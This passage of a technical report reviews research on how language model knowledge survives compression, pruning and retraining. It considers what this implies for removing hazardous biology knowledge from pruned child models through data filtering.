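Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tried to separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the test. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways and did not retrain them. One of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, was itself pruned from a larger model. Four of the methods were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which developers use in practice. GPTQ is a form of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

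Wang and Bagci tested the models on 16 tasks, including adding numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in the prompt, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from public benchmarks such as MMLU. Each task had four answer formats. In one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, so the model only had to rank them. In the other three, the model had to write the answer alone, inside a short piece of JSON (a format for structured data), or twice with a comma in between.

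To compare tasks, they corrected for guessing. If a is the damaged model's accuracy, a₀ the undamaged model's accuracy and k the accuracy of pure guessing, the share of the ability that survives is:

c = (a − k) / (a₀ − k)

They then fitted this share with a simple formula:

c = exp(−n · h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task. The fragility exponent n measures how quickly a given task in a given format fails as the damage increases. With no damage, h is zero and c is 1. Suppose one task has an exponent of 1 and another has an exponent of 2. When half of the ability on the first task survives, only a quarter of the ability on the second does, because doubling the exponent squares the surviving fraction (0.5² = 0.25).

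Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ matched the order under random damage almost as closely, at 0.875. This matters because the formula would predict very little if each kind of damage had its own set of exponents. Wanda and SparseGPT use calibration data to choose which weights to remove, but this mostly changed how much damage a model could take and had little effect on which tasks failed first.

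Wang and Bagci measured a model's exponents under random damage, estimated the strength of a real compression method from four tasks, and used both to predict accuracy on the other twelve. Their predictions were off by 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. Two runs of the same random damage differ by about 12 points, so there was little room to improve the predictions. Exponents from other model families gave almost equally accurate predictions.

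### Secure and common answers last longest

The best predictor of a task's fragility that Wang and Bagci found was the answer margin, which they measured before damaging the model. It is the average gap between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. A large margin means that damage is less likely to change the answer. The margin explained about 63% of the differences in fragility between tasks and was a better predictor than the undamaged model's accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain which tasks fail first.

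They give a short argument for why the margin matters. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by a margin m, and damage shifts that preference by a random amount whose typical size is σ. The model keeps answering correctly unless the shift cancels the margin, so survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. In the formula for c, however, n belongs to the task and h to the damage, and they enter as a product. Both can be true only if n is a power of the margin:

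n ∝ m^(−β)

In their data, β was usually close to 2, though estimates for individual models ranged from 0.7 to 3.1. If β is 2, halving the margin multiplies the exponent by four, so when 80% of a secure ability survives, about 41% of an ability with half its margin does (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Researchers disagree about whether knowledge survives pruning partly because they test different facts. Every model answered questions about the capitals of well-known countries by a wide margin, and these answers lasted longest as weights were removed. The factual questions from MMLU had middling margins, and models began to fail them sooner than the average task. A study that tests facts with wide margins will therefore find that more knowledge survives than a study that tests facts with narrow ones.

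It probably also helps explain Jin and colleagues' result. Their models had to write an answer whether or not the prompt included a passage, so the answer format was the same in both cases. But an answer that appears in the prompt is likely to have a much larger margin than a piece of trivia learned in training.

Within a task, rare answers tend to disappear first. Wang and Bagci took the facts that the undamaged model knew and counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text. For capitals, they counted how often the country and its capital occur together. The correlation between frequency and how well a fact survived was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ, a set of school science questions. It was only 0.08 for a control task in which the model had to look up codes in the prompt, so frequency should hardly matter. The effect appeared under each of the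 seven kinds of damage.

The frequency of the answer matters here, not the fame of the subject. When countries appeared equally often in Dolma, knowledge of capitals with more common names survived better, but the country's frequency made no consistent difference when capitals were equally common. Wang and Bagci use this to explain a conflicting 2026 result from Wu and colleagues, who found that compression spared knowledge about obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci say Wu's group sorted facts by the subject's popularity and did not check whether the original model knew them.

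Frequency had the smallest effect of the three properties that Wang and Bagci compared. The share of ability that survived differed by 17 percentage points between the most and least common quarters of answers, by 33 points between the most and least secure quarters of tasks, and by 42 points between the easiest and hardest answer formats. But capitals and school science are not especially rare. Even Bulgaria and Sofia occur together more than 540,000 times in Dolma. The effect of frequency could be larger for a laboratory detail that appears in a few dozen papers, but nobody has measured it for such details.

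The margin is a poor predictor of whether an individual fact survives compression, and frequency is only a moderate one. The most useful predictor was whether the fact had survived random damage to the model, which correlated at 0.58 to 0.71 with its survival under the three compression methods. Before pruning a parent model, a developer could randomly damage copies of it and record which hazardous questions they still answer.

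The output of a damaged model rarely shows that knowledge has been lost. Its answers remain fluent, and its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy. When a damaged model gave the wrong capital, its answer was usually more common in text than the right one.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A compressed model can often choose the right answer after it has lost the ability to write it. Compared with choosing the answer, the fragility exponent was 1.4 times as high for writing the bare answer, 2.1 times as high for writing it in JSON, and 6.5 times as high for writing it twice.

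Suppose a parent scores 70% on a four-option test and its pruned version scores 52%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 45 and 27 points, so the pruned model keeps 60% of the parent's ability to choose the answer. It then keeps about 49% of the ability to write the answer (0.60^1.4). Someone comparing only the raw scores would conclude that the model had kept 74% of its knowledge (52/70).

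Format and task act almost independently. A task that fails early in one format also tends to fail early in the others, and Wang and Bagci explained about 89% of the variation in the logarithms of the exponents by adding one number for the task and one for the format. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the factor of 1.4 multiplies whatever exponent a task already has.

That factor is an average over different kinds of writing. In eight of the 16 tasks, the bare answer is only the letter of one of the options shown to the model. Free recall, in which the model has to produce a name or term unaided, may well be more fragile. The factor also depends on the scoring. When Wang and Bagci assumed that a model could never guess a written answer correctly, choosing an answer was more robust than writing one in only five of the eight models.

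A test that accepts only one answer format can also make a model's loss of knowledge look much greater than it is. When damaged models had to write an answer twice in a required form, 83% of their errors broke the template, and most of those outputs still contained the correct answer. The same damaged model was right 69% of the time when asked the same question without the template.

Wang and Bagci also re-examined 20 earlier studies and could recalculate 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format.

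### Limits of the shared order

The order holds only for short answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on four tasks with long outputs, including maths with written steps and programming. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task would keep roughly the same place in the order under random noise and under Wanda, but only 10 did. In three of the four models, maths was more fragile under Wanda than under noise. The severe loss of reasoning that *UNICOMP* reports involves this kind of task, so the formula doesn't fully explain it.

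GPTQ is another exception. Within a model, abilities were lost in an order similar to that under random damage, but the order was almost unrelated between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with above 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. A developer therefore can't assume that the order found in one quantized model applies to another.

Calibration data may matter more than these results suggest, because Wang and Bagci used the same general web text for all three compression methods. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on maths and science problems instead of web text, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, and the model still did well on the knowledge tests. Calibrating on biology might similarly protect biology knowledge, but they did not test this.

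The effect of removing parts of a model can also depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads that help a model retrieve a name from its prompt, and compared models at the same level of direct damage. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but about three quarters of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. The study concerns one narrow skill rather than stored facts, and von Rad and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerate compression better. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large parent.

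For this report, the biggest gap is that none of the damaged models were retrained. Wanda and SparseGPT also leave a model's shape unchanged. Randomly removing neurons and layers is closer to how developers make a child model, but developers choose which parts to remove by score and then retrain the result on billions of tokens.

### Scores from a finished model family

Mistral made the Ministral models by pruning a 24-billion-parameter parent and retraining after each cut, so their scores measure the knowledge left after both pruning and retraining. The scores below come from *Ministral 3*. The figure in brackets is the share of the parent's score that the child keeps, after subtracting 25 points from MMLU scores to account for guessing. NaturalQS is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

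| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (choosing) | 81.0 | 79.4 (97%) | 76.1 (91%) | 70.7 (82%) |
| TriviaQA (writing) | 79.3 | 74.9 (94%) | 68.1 (86%) | 59.2 (75%) |
| NaturalQS (writing) | 34.4 | 29.9 (87%) | 25.8 (75%) | 21.9 (64%) |
| MATH (writing with steps) | 55.8 | 67.6 (121%) | 62.6 (112%) | 60.1 (108%) |

At every size, the children keep less of the parent's ability to write factual answers than to choose them. This fits the order that Wang and Bagci found. However, the tests differ between rows in their questions as well as their format.

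The smallest child has about an eighth of the parent's parameters but still scores three quarters as well on TriviaQA. The children could have relearned many facts from the text or the teacher's probabilities during their long retraining, so this score doesn't measure how much of the parent's trivia knowledge survived pruning. The MATH scores show how much retraining can change a model, since all three children beat their parent and removing weights is unlikely to have taught them mathematics.

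Results from other model families make the scores even harder to interpret. In Mistral's own tests, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 64.0 on TriviaQA, higher than the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, so a small model can evidently reach this level without inheriting Mistral's weights. Jin and colleagues found that separately trained small models also recall fewer facts, so the steady fall from 79.3 to 59.2 may partly reflect how much a network of each size can hold. To isolate what the children inherited, Mistral would need to test them immediately after each cut, and also test models of the same shape that started with random weights and had the same retraining.

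### Reasoning and arithmetic after depth pruning

Removing whole layers seems to harm reasoning in a way that retraining doesn't easily repair. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested the 4-billion-parameter Minitron model that has half of its parent's layers, after it had been distilled on about 94 billion tokens. They fine-tuned it further on answers to instructions so that it could attempt their tests. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, a programming test, which are 49.2% and 34.3% of the unpruned model's scores.

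The team also tested the model on arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have single-digit answers and no steps to write out. The parent got 58% right. After pruning, accuracy fell to 13%, barely better than picking a digit at random, and the finished model still had not recovered. The model therefore lost more than the ability to write long solutions. In one example, another pruned model used the correct method but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.

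In more controlled experiments, researchers removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on responses from the original models. Llama recovered to about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required it to write. Training directly on GSM8K math problems raised Llama's score on new problems of the same kind from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the 79.3% it scored before pruning.

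The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When Wang and Bagci corrected the multiple-choice results for guessing, the gap between the two kinds of test roughly halved. By their calculation, the fine-tuned models lost 34% of their arithmetic ability, within the 24% to 41% range for the multiple-choice tests. Shrestha and colleagues treat the Minitron result as only suggestive, because that model differs from their own in many ways. They also note that its developers reported better results after further training on maths and code.

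What a pruned model loses also depends on whether the developer narrows its layers or removes some of them. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, the Minitron model with narrower layers scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and the one with fewer layers scored 30.0%. On MMLU, the narrower model scored 58.0% and the one with fewer layers scored 60.9%. A developer who chose between them on MMLU alone would pick the one that is much worse at maths.

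### What a short recovery run restores

Sengupta and colleagues measured how performance depends on the pruning ratio r, the fraction of parameters removed. They fitted results from ten models with the formula:

L = L₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

L₀ is the original score and L is the score after pruning. A larger α means a steeper decline. P₀ is a constant that corrects the fit at low pruning ratios. The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 and fitted the formula again. The last two columns give the share of the original score that the formula predicts when half the parameters are removed.

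| Kind of test | α before | α after | Kept at r = 0.5, before | Kept at r = 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.47 | 46% | 62% |
| Answering questions | 2.42 | 2.39 | 27% | 25% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.22 | 0.24 | 82% | 76% |

Recovery training made the models noticeably better at predicting text but did not improve their question answering. A pruned model can therefore become fluent again but still be poor at answering questions correctly, and its prediction loss would not reveal this.

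Sengupta and colleagues go too far in taking the result as evidence that retraining struggles to restore knowledge retrieval. In their question-answering test, CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, so the answers are in the prompt and not only in the weights. CoQA also requires free-text answers. When the team pruned a mixture-of-experts model and added a multiple-choice test, CommonsenseQA, scores on that test declined much more gently, with an α of 0.52 against 3.53 for CoQA. Answer format could account for much of this difference.

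The improvement in text prediction is also less general than it looks, because WikiText supplied the training samples and was one of the two tests in that group. The experiment used only 1,000 samples, while a round of Minitron retraining uses 94 billion tokens. It shows that abilities can recover at different speeds, but not what level they reach after a full retraining run.

### What this implies for hazardous knowledge

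None of these researchers tested hazardous knowledge, so we can only infer how early pruning would remove it. Common textbook background probably outlasts rare technical detail. A parent model is trained on thousands of explanations of how viruses enter cells, and it can probably lose many weights before it loses that knowledge. A particular reagent, strain or laboratory condition may appear in only a handful of papers.

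If the results for capital cities carry over to pathogens, a pathogen's fame would be a poor guide to which facts about it survive pruning. A question about a famous virus may have an obscure technical term as its answer, and the model would lose that term sooner than it would lose "mosquitoes" as the answer to a question about an obscure virus.

Multiple-choice scores such as those on WMDP may then overstate how much of the knowledge a person could use, even when the model can't use shortcuts to guess well. Suppose a pruned model keeps 80% of its above-chance ability to choose answers about textbook biology, and the parent held technical details with half the margin, which multiplies the fragility exponent by four. If writing an answer multiplies the exponent by another 1.4, the model would keep 0.8^5.6, or about 29%, of its ability to write those details. The inputs are invented, and Wang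 and Bagci fitted the formula to models without retraining, so the example illustrates how large the gap could be but does not estimate it for any real model.

A child that has lost half its layers may also be bad at combining facts and noticing mistakes, even if its MMLU score has hardly changed. This is only weak protection, because a person or a second model could do the reasoning and use the child only to look up facts. The child's errors could hinder this use, since a damaged model tends to replace a rare answer with a more common one, with little sign that the answer is uncertain.

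Asking a child model to write an answer is too demanding a test of whether the parent's knowledge is still in the weights. A model that can no longer produce a technical term but still ranks it above the alternatives has kept some information about it, and fine-tuning might build on that. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what the child model would tell a user today but still be the better indication of what it inherited.

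## How long inherited knowledge lasts under retraining

After pruning, a child model trains on billions of new tokens, which could restore what the parent knew or overwrite it. Researchers can test how much the inherited weights still matter by training a second model of the same shape from random weights on the same text and comparing the two. Xu, Lu and colleagues (June 2026) did this in *Small LLMs*, using the Llama 3.1 8B architecture. They trained a parent on 200 billion tokens of DCLM, the web corpus that also supplied most of the *Deep Ignorance* training text, and pruned it with six methods. They then retrained the children by next-token prediction on more of the same corpus, using between 10 and 500 billion tokens for the four structured methods.

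With width pruning that removed half the parameters, the child averaged 66.3% on eight multiple-choice tests after 50 billion tokens of retraining. Guessing would score about 34%. A model of the same shape, trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens, averaged 59.9%. It caught up with a longer run, averaging 67.5% after 250 billion tokens, which equals the parent's 200 billion plus the child's 50 billion.

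After pruning but before any retraining, this child model averaged 33.5%, no better than guessing, so testing it then would have revealed nothing left of the parent. But after 50 billion tokens of retraining, its inherited weights still put it 6.4 points ahead of a model that started from random weights.

### Why the head start shrinks

The pruned models' lead over a random start was largest after short retraining. For width pruning, it was roughly 15 percentage points after 10 billion tokens and about one point after 500 billion. The table shows how much lower the pruned child's prediction loss on held-out DCLM text was than the random start's, for models with half their parameters removed.

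| Method | What it removes | 30 billion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Minitron, width | Channels and neurons | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLAP | Attention heads and neurons | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels and neurons, chosen by extra training | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

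The lead probably shrinks mostly because the randomly initialized model catches up. A model learns the most common patterns of language in its first tens of billions of tokens, and the pruned child already has many of them. Later tokens teach both models less, so the gap narrows. It had not closed after 500 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as the parent was trained on. For all four methods, the lead was slightly larger at 500 billion tokens than at 250 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, so this small rise may be noise, but the lead shows no sign of disappearing.

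Removing more of the parent also shrinks the lead, at least for depth pruning. After 50 billion tokens, the depth-pruned child led by 3.7 points with half the parameters removed, 1.2 points at a pruning ratio of 62.5%, 0.7 at 75% and −0.2 at 81.3%. At that last ratio, only two of the parent's 32 layers remain, without the 30 they were trained with. Xu and colleagues say the advantage nearly vanishes at their highest ratio, but their width-pruned child, which keeps a narrow version of every layer, still led by 5.1 points at 81.3%, compared with 6.4 at 50%. Many released children are this small relative to their parents, so the pruning method matters a good deal.

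The advantage lasts longest under unstructured pruning. With half the weights removed by Wanda and 50 billion tokens of retraining, the child averaged 68.1%, against 67.2% for a random start with 250 billion tokens. For SparseGPT the figures were 67.5% and 66.3%, so both margins are only about a point. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surviving weight values carry information that extra text doesn't easily replace. They also note that the random start was at a disadvantage because it had to train with the same fixed pattern of zeros, and earlier research found that such networks tend to get stuck. FLAP, a structured method, also beat its random start with 250 billion tokens, by 66.5% to 65.1%, so the advantage at that budget isn't limited to unstructured pruning.

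These results don't measure how long hazardous knowledge lasts. Xu and colleagues did not filter hazardous subjects out of the retraining text, and their tests cover common sense, school science and reading. The shrinking lead therefore doesn't give a rate of forgetting. Suppose a filter had removed virology from the retraining text. The random-start model would never learn virology, so the child's lead on virology questions could shrink only as fast as the child forgot. But the child would probably forget faster than it did here, because the new text would no longer refresh what it had inherited. Filtering could therefore make the lead shrink more slowly or more quickly, and the published scores can't separate the two effects.

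Comparing children of different parents gives clearer evidence of inheritance. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and retrained its children on the same DCLM text. After 500 billion tokens, the width-pruned child of Meta's model averaged 72.1%, while the matching child of the 200-billion-token parent averaged 69.6%. For depth pruning, the scores were 69.2% and 68.1%. Yet within each pair, the two children predicted held-out DCLM text about equally well. Something from Meta's longer training had survived 500 billion tokens of retraining without showing up in the loss on that kind of text. It may have been general skill more than particular facts, but a developer who watches only the retraining loss could miss either kind of inherited knowledge.

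Xu and colleagues did not test retraining by distillation, which might change these results. If the unfiltered parent were the teacher, distillation would give the child another source of the parent's knowledge.

### Output changes fast, internal representations change slowly

When a model stops giving an answer, comparing scores doesn't show whether it has lost the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) studied this question in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

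In the main version, the language has 24 symbols at each level, and each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of symbols at the level below, much as one idea can have six phrasings. Four rounds of expansion turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on these sequences for a million steps. Then they deleted three of each symbol's six phrasings and continued training for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only the other three.

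This resembles data filtering in that training never penalized the deleted rules, which just stopped appearing. But here a kept phrasing appears wherever a deleted one might have, so the model is constantly trained to produce something else. Filtered text contains few passages where a hazardous answer would fit, so training on it may do less to suppress such answers.

Luo and colleagues tracked the deleted rules in three ways:

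- They let the model generate sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule.
- They took a sequence, swapped one phrasing for a deleted one with the same meaning, and compared the model's internal activations. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent.
- They put deleted rules in the context and measured how well the model predicted a continuation that used only kept rules.

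The model's use of the deleted rules fell from half of all expansions to almost none early in retraining. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 long afterward, and the model could still interpret deleted rules that appeared in its context. Both began to decline at about the same time, only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Rules higher in the hierarchy took longer to suppress. The time grew in proportion to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of phrasings kept and ℓ is the level. With three phrasings kept, each level took about 1.7 (√3) times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues relate this to the size of the training signal. Deleting a high-level rule changes the probability of any given next token only slightly, so each training step suppresses the rule less. Their derivation holds strictly only for the bottom level, but the measured times fit the formula at all four levels.

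### How learning rate and weight decay set the pace

The learning rate, written η, controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its adjustments so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the error signal is. If the signal keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the distance it travels grows in proportion to the number of steps t. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel, and the distance grows with the square root of t:

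- steady push: distance ≈ η · t, so the time to travel a given distance is proportional to 1/η
- random jitter: distance ≈ η · √t, so the time is proportional to 1/η²

The measured times matched this prediction at learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The time to suppress output scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose the internal representations scaled as 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. Retraining steadily pushes the model not to use the deleted rules, while its internal representations of them degrade as random adjustments accumulate.

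To test whether continued suppression was destroying the representations, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was already very low. Use of the deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. In another test, the researchers pulled the weights gently back toward their pretrained values at every step. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run and hardly affected the suppression.

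Most developers lower the learning rate during training. Xu and colleagues, for example, reduced it to a tenth of its peak. If the 1/η² rule holds for large models, random drift at the end of such a run is a hundred times slower than at the peak, so most of the erosion happens early and extra tokens at the end cause little more.

Weight decay adds another kind of erosion. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

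θ ← (1 − ηλ) · θ

If nothing in the training rebuilds a weight, weight decay shrinks it to about 37% of its starting value after 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. When Luo and colleagues chose settings that made this time shorter than the time for random drift, the model lost its representations of the deleted rules after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. When it was longer, drift erased the representations first and weight decay made little difference.

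### English, French and the cost of relearning

The researchers then repeated the experiment with real text. They trained models with 34 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of documents in which each sentence appeared at random in either English or French. A translation program supplied the missing versions. They then continued training on English alone.

The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps, and its internal representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100. Luo and colleagues measured this deterioration by comparing the activations for ordinary sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The more similar the activations, the less the model encodes the sentence's meaning. Fine-tuning on French alone had the same effect on English, and an English–Turkish pair behaved similarly, even though those languages share much less structure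 than English and French.

The speed of relearning changed at the same point. When the researchers returned to bilingual text after 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more of English, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never trained on French. Both learned French much faster than a model with random weights, because much of what they had learned from English carries over. Relearning a subject faster than a model with random weights is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of the subject survived.

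Relearning can be slow even when a model still has the knowledge. In the artificial-language experiment, relearning the deleted rules began to take longer while the internal representations were still intact, because the new training first had to undo the suppression. For most of that intermediate period, the model still relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new, randomly initialized model learned them. By the end of the longest run, it kept that advantage only at the top level and relearned the three lower levels more slowly than the new model learned them.

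In the bilingual experiment, 1,000 steps used about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the original training. A round of Minitron retraining is a similar share of its parent's training. If large child models forgot at the same relative pace, ordinary retraining on filtered text would erase a lot of their inherited knowledge, but there is little evidence that they do. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files from which they had removed certain formatting styles, and saw the two timescales separate only in limited cases.

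### Turning steps into tokens

The weight-decay formula gives a rough sense of scale for a large model. Take a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, so that each step shrinks a weight by 0.001%:

1/(ηλ) = 1/(0.0001 × 0.1) = 100,000 steps

At 4 million tokens a step, weight decay would shrink a weight that training does not rebuild to about 37% of its starting value after 400 billion tokens. The weight would keep 79% of that value after a Minitron round of 94 billion tokens, or about 23,500 steps, and almost none of it after 9 trillion tokens, the upper figure Meta reports for Llama 3.2.

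These numbers illustrate the formula and don't forecast what happens to a real child model. The bilingual model used a learning rate of 0.00006 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, for which the formula gives about 167,000 steps, but its French representations began to deteriorate after about 100. A version without weight decay behaved similarly, so other processes can evidently destroy knowledge more than a thousand times sooner than weight decay would.

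Knowledge may also outlast the estimate. The calculation assumes that nothing rebuilds the weight, but a neuron that contributes to both virology and cooking keeps getting useful adjustments from text about cooking, which may or may not preserve its contribution to virology. The learning rate usually falls during the run, which slows both decay and drift. The result also depends heavily on settings that developers choose for other reasons. Xu and colleagues used a decay coefficient of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and their batch size, the formula then gives a million steps, or 4.2 trillion tokens, while their longest run had about 119,000 steps.

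Developers also tend to choose settings that preserve what the parent learned, because they want the child to inherit its abilities. Xu and colleagues tried several learning rates for each run and kept the one with the lowest training loss. They note that a poor choice in retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier abilities during new training. A developer who prevents the child from forgetting general chemistry and biology may also preserve hazardous knowledge in both subjects.

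### Forgetting in continued pretraining

Apart from the pruning, retraining a child is a form of continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes training a finished model on new text. Continued pretraining experiments show how long a model retains particular material. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced a small part of the text with their own documents and compared the result with the institute's released model, which had trained on otherwise identical data.

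A single exposure to a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. For documents that the model encountered in the first sixth of the stage, no more than 21% of the measured peak effect remained at the end, at least 42 billion tokens later. When the researchers inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

Knowledge from a hazardous paper that appeared once, early in a parent's training on trillions of tokens, has therefore probably faded before anyone prunes the parent. The knowledge that remains is more likely to have come from many documents, or from the last stage of training, where developers often concentrate scientific text. It is therefore harder to remove by filtering the retraining data, though filtering also ends the repetition that made it durable.

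*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates the balance between repetition and forgetting with 10,000 separate memories, a few of which appear often and most rarely. Each appearance strengthens a memory, and every 32 updates all memories lose 1.5% of their strength. Common memories stay close to full strength, while rare ones fade. At that rate, a memory that stopped appearing would lose half its strength in about 1,500 updates, and a common one would last longer only because it started stronger. Real networks don't store facts separately like this, so knowledge that shares weights with other subjects may fade differently.

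Studies of real models support the idea that well-learned material lasts longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on a version of OLMo 2 7B that had already learned to follow instructions. After further training on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, the model forgot least about the examples that its base version already predicted well. Pruning likewise destroys insecure answers before secure ones. Textbook biology may therefore survive both pruning and retraining better than obscure laboratory detail.

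Forgetting also seems to slow over time. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) models the loss of newly learned facts as a power law in the number of training steps. Under a power law, if half the knowledge remains after 1,000 steps and a quarter after 10,000, an eighth remains after 100,000. Each further halving takes ten times as long, so a small remnant can persist for a long time. The paper also found that smaller batches speed up forgetting, which is another reason not to apply step counts from small experiments to large training runs.

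Models forget some of what they learned even when the new text is just like the old. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports a marked decline when the later data had the same source and mixture as the earlier data. An abrupt change of subject adds to the forgetting. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), models trained first on artificial sequences or code and then on ordinary language began to lose the earlier skill as soon as the text changed. Keeping the earlier material at 5% of every batch prevented this loss.

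Given that last result, a filter that misses some hazardous documents might help a model retain hazardous knowledge during retraining. The *Deep Ignorance* term list missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in its own test set. If such documents made up 1% of the unfiltered text, the missed ones would make up about 0.02% of the filtered text, far below the 5% in the experiment. Nobody appears to have measured the smallest share that would maintain a model's knowledge of a subject.

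Continued pretraining seems to erase less at the scale of released models than the small experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that their developers had trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterward, because average scores can hide forgetting when newly learned facts offset lost ones.

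Lucky guesses also create false cases of forgetting, so they subtracted the number expected by chance. With k options per question, and accuracy a before training and b after it, the expected share is:

chance forgetting = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after retraining, chance alone would make 3% of all questions go from right to wrong (0.3/3 × 0.3). If 10% actually went from right to wrong, the model would have forgotten the answers to about 7%, even though its average score had not changed.

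After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting across subjects. Larger models forgot slightly less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the coding ones. These figures may still overstate the loss. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might put the answer in a block of code after its response, and the test would count this as an error. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar count for models trained further on newer text, and reports that they learned new facts without catastrophic forgetting.

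None of these models were pruned before the extra training. A freshly pruned model makes large errors at first, and its weights may have to change more than those of an intact model. On the other hand, nobody had filtered the tested subjects out of the new text, so some of it probably refreshed the old knowledge.

### Whether related harmless text keeps knowledge alive

A filtered retraining set still contains plenty of biology, because most filters are designed to keep ordinary material on cells, vaccines and immunology. Processing this text may use some of the same weights as the removed subject. The closest evidence comes from unlearning research that tests whether harmless text can bring back knowledge a developer has tried to remove.

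*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, describes models that regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on harmless data that doesn't contain it. It attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, so the retraining text might not need to be about biology. A model never trained on the content should not acquire it this way.

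Fine-tuning on general text can also restore little of the unlearned knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models still scored well below the original model on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on WikiText soon restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. The unlearning method, the amount of training or the model could explain the difference.

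*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why related text revives knowledge. Training on one text also changes the model's predictions on other texts, and the change is larger when the model uses its weights in similar ways for both. Training on related text could therefore strengthen the hidden knowledge more than it strengthens the model's tendency to withhold it. But the theory covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, and a parent model's hazardous knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

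All these experiments concern the revival of knowledge after a short burst of fine-tuning. For a child model, the question is whether harmless text can maintain knowledge of a subject through hundreds of billions of tokens. A result from Banaei and colleagues bears on this. After they trained a model on inserted papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, it also assigned about 4% more probability per token to arXiv papers it had never trained on. The inserted papers gained only about 2% more than their unseen partners, so the training had taught the model more about such papers in general than about any particular one.

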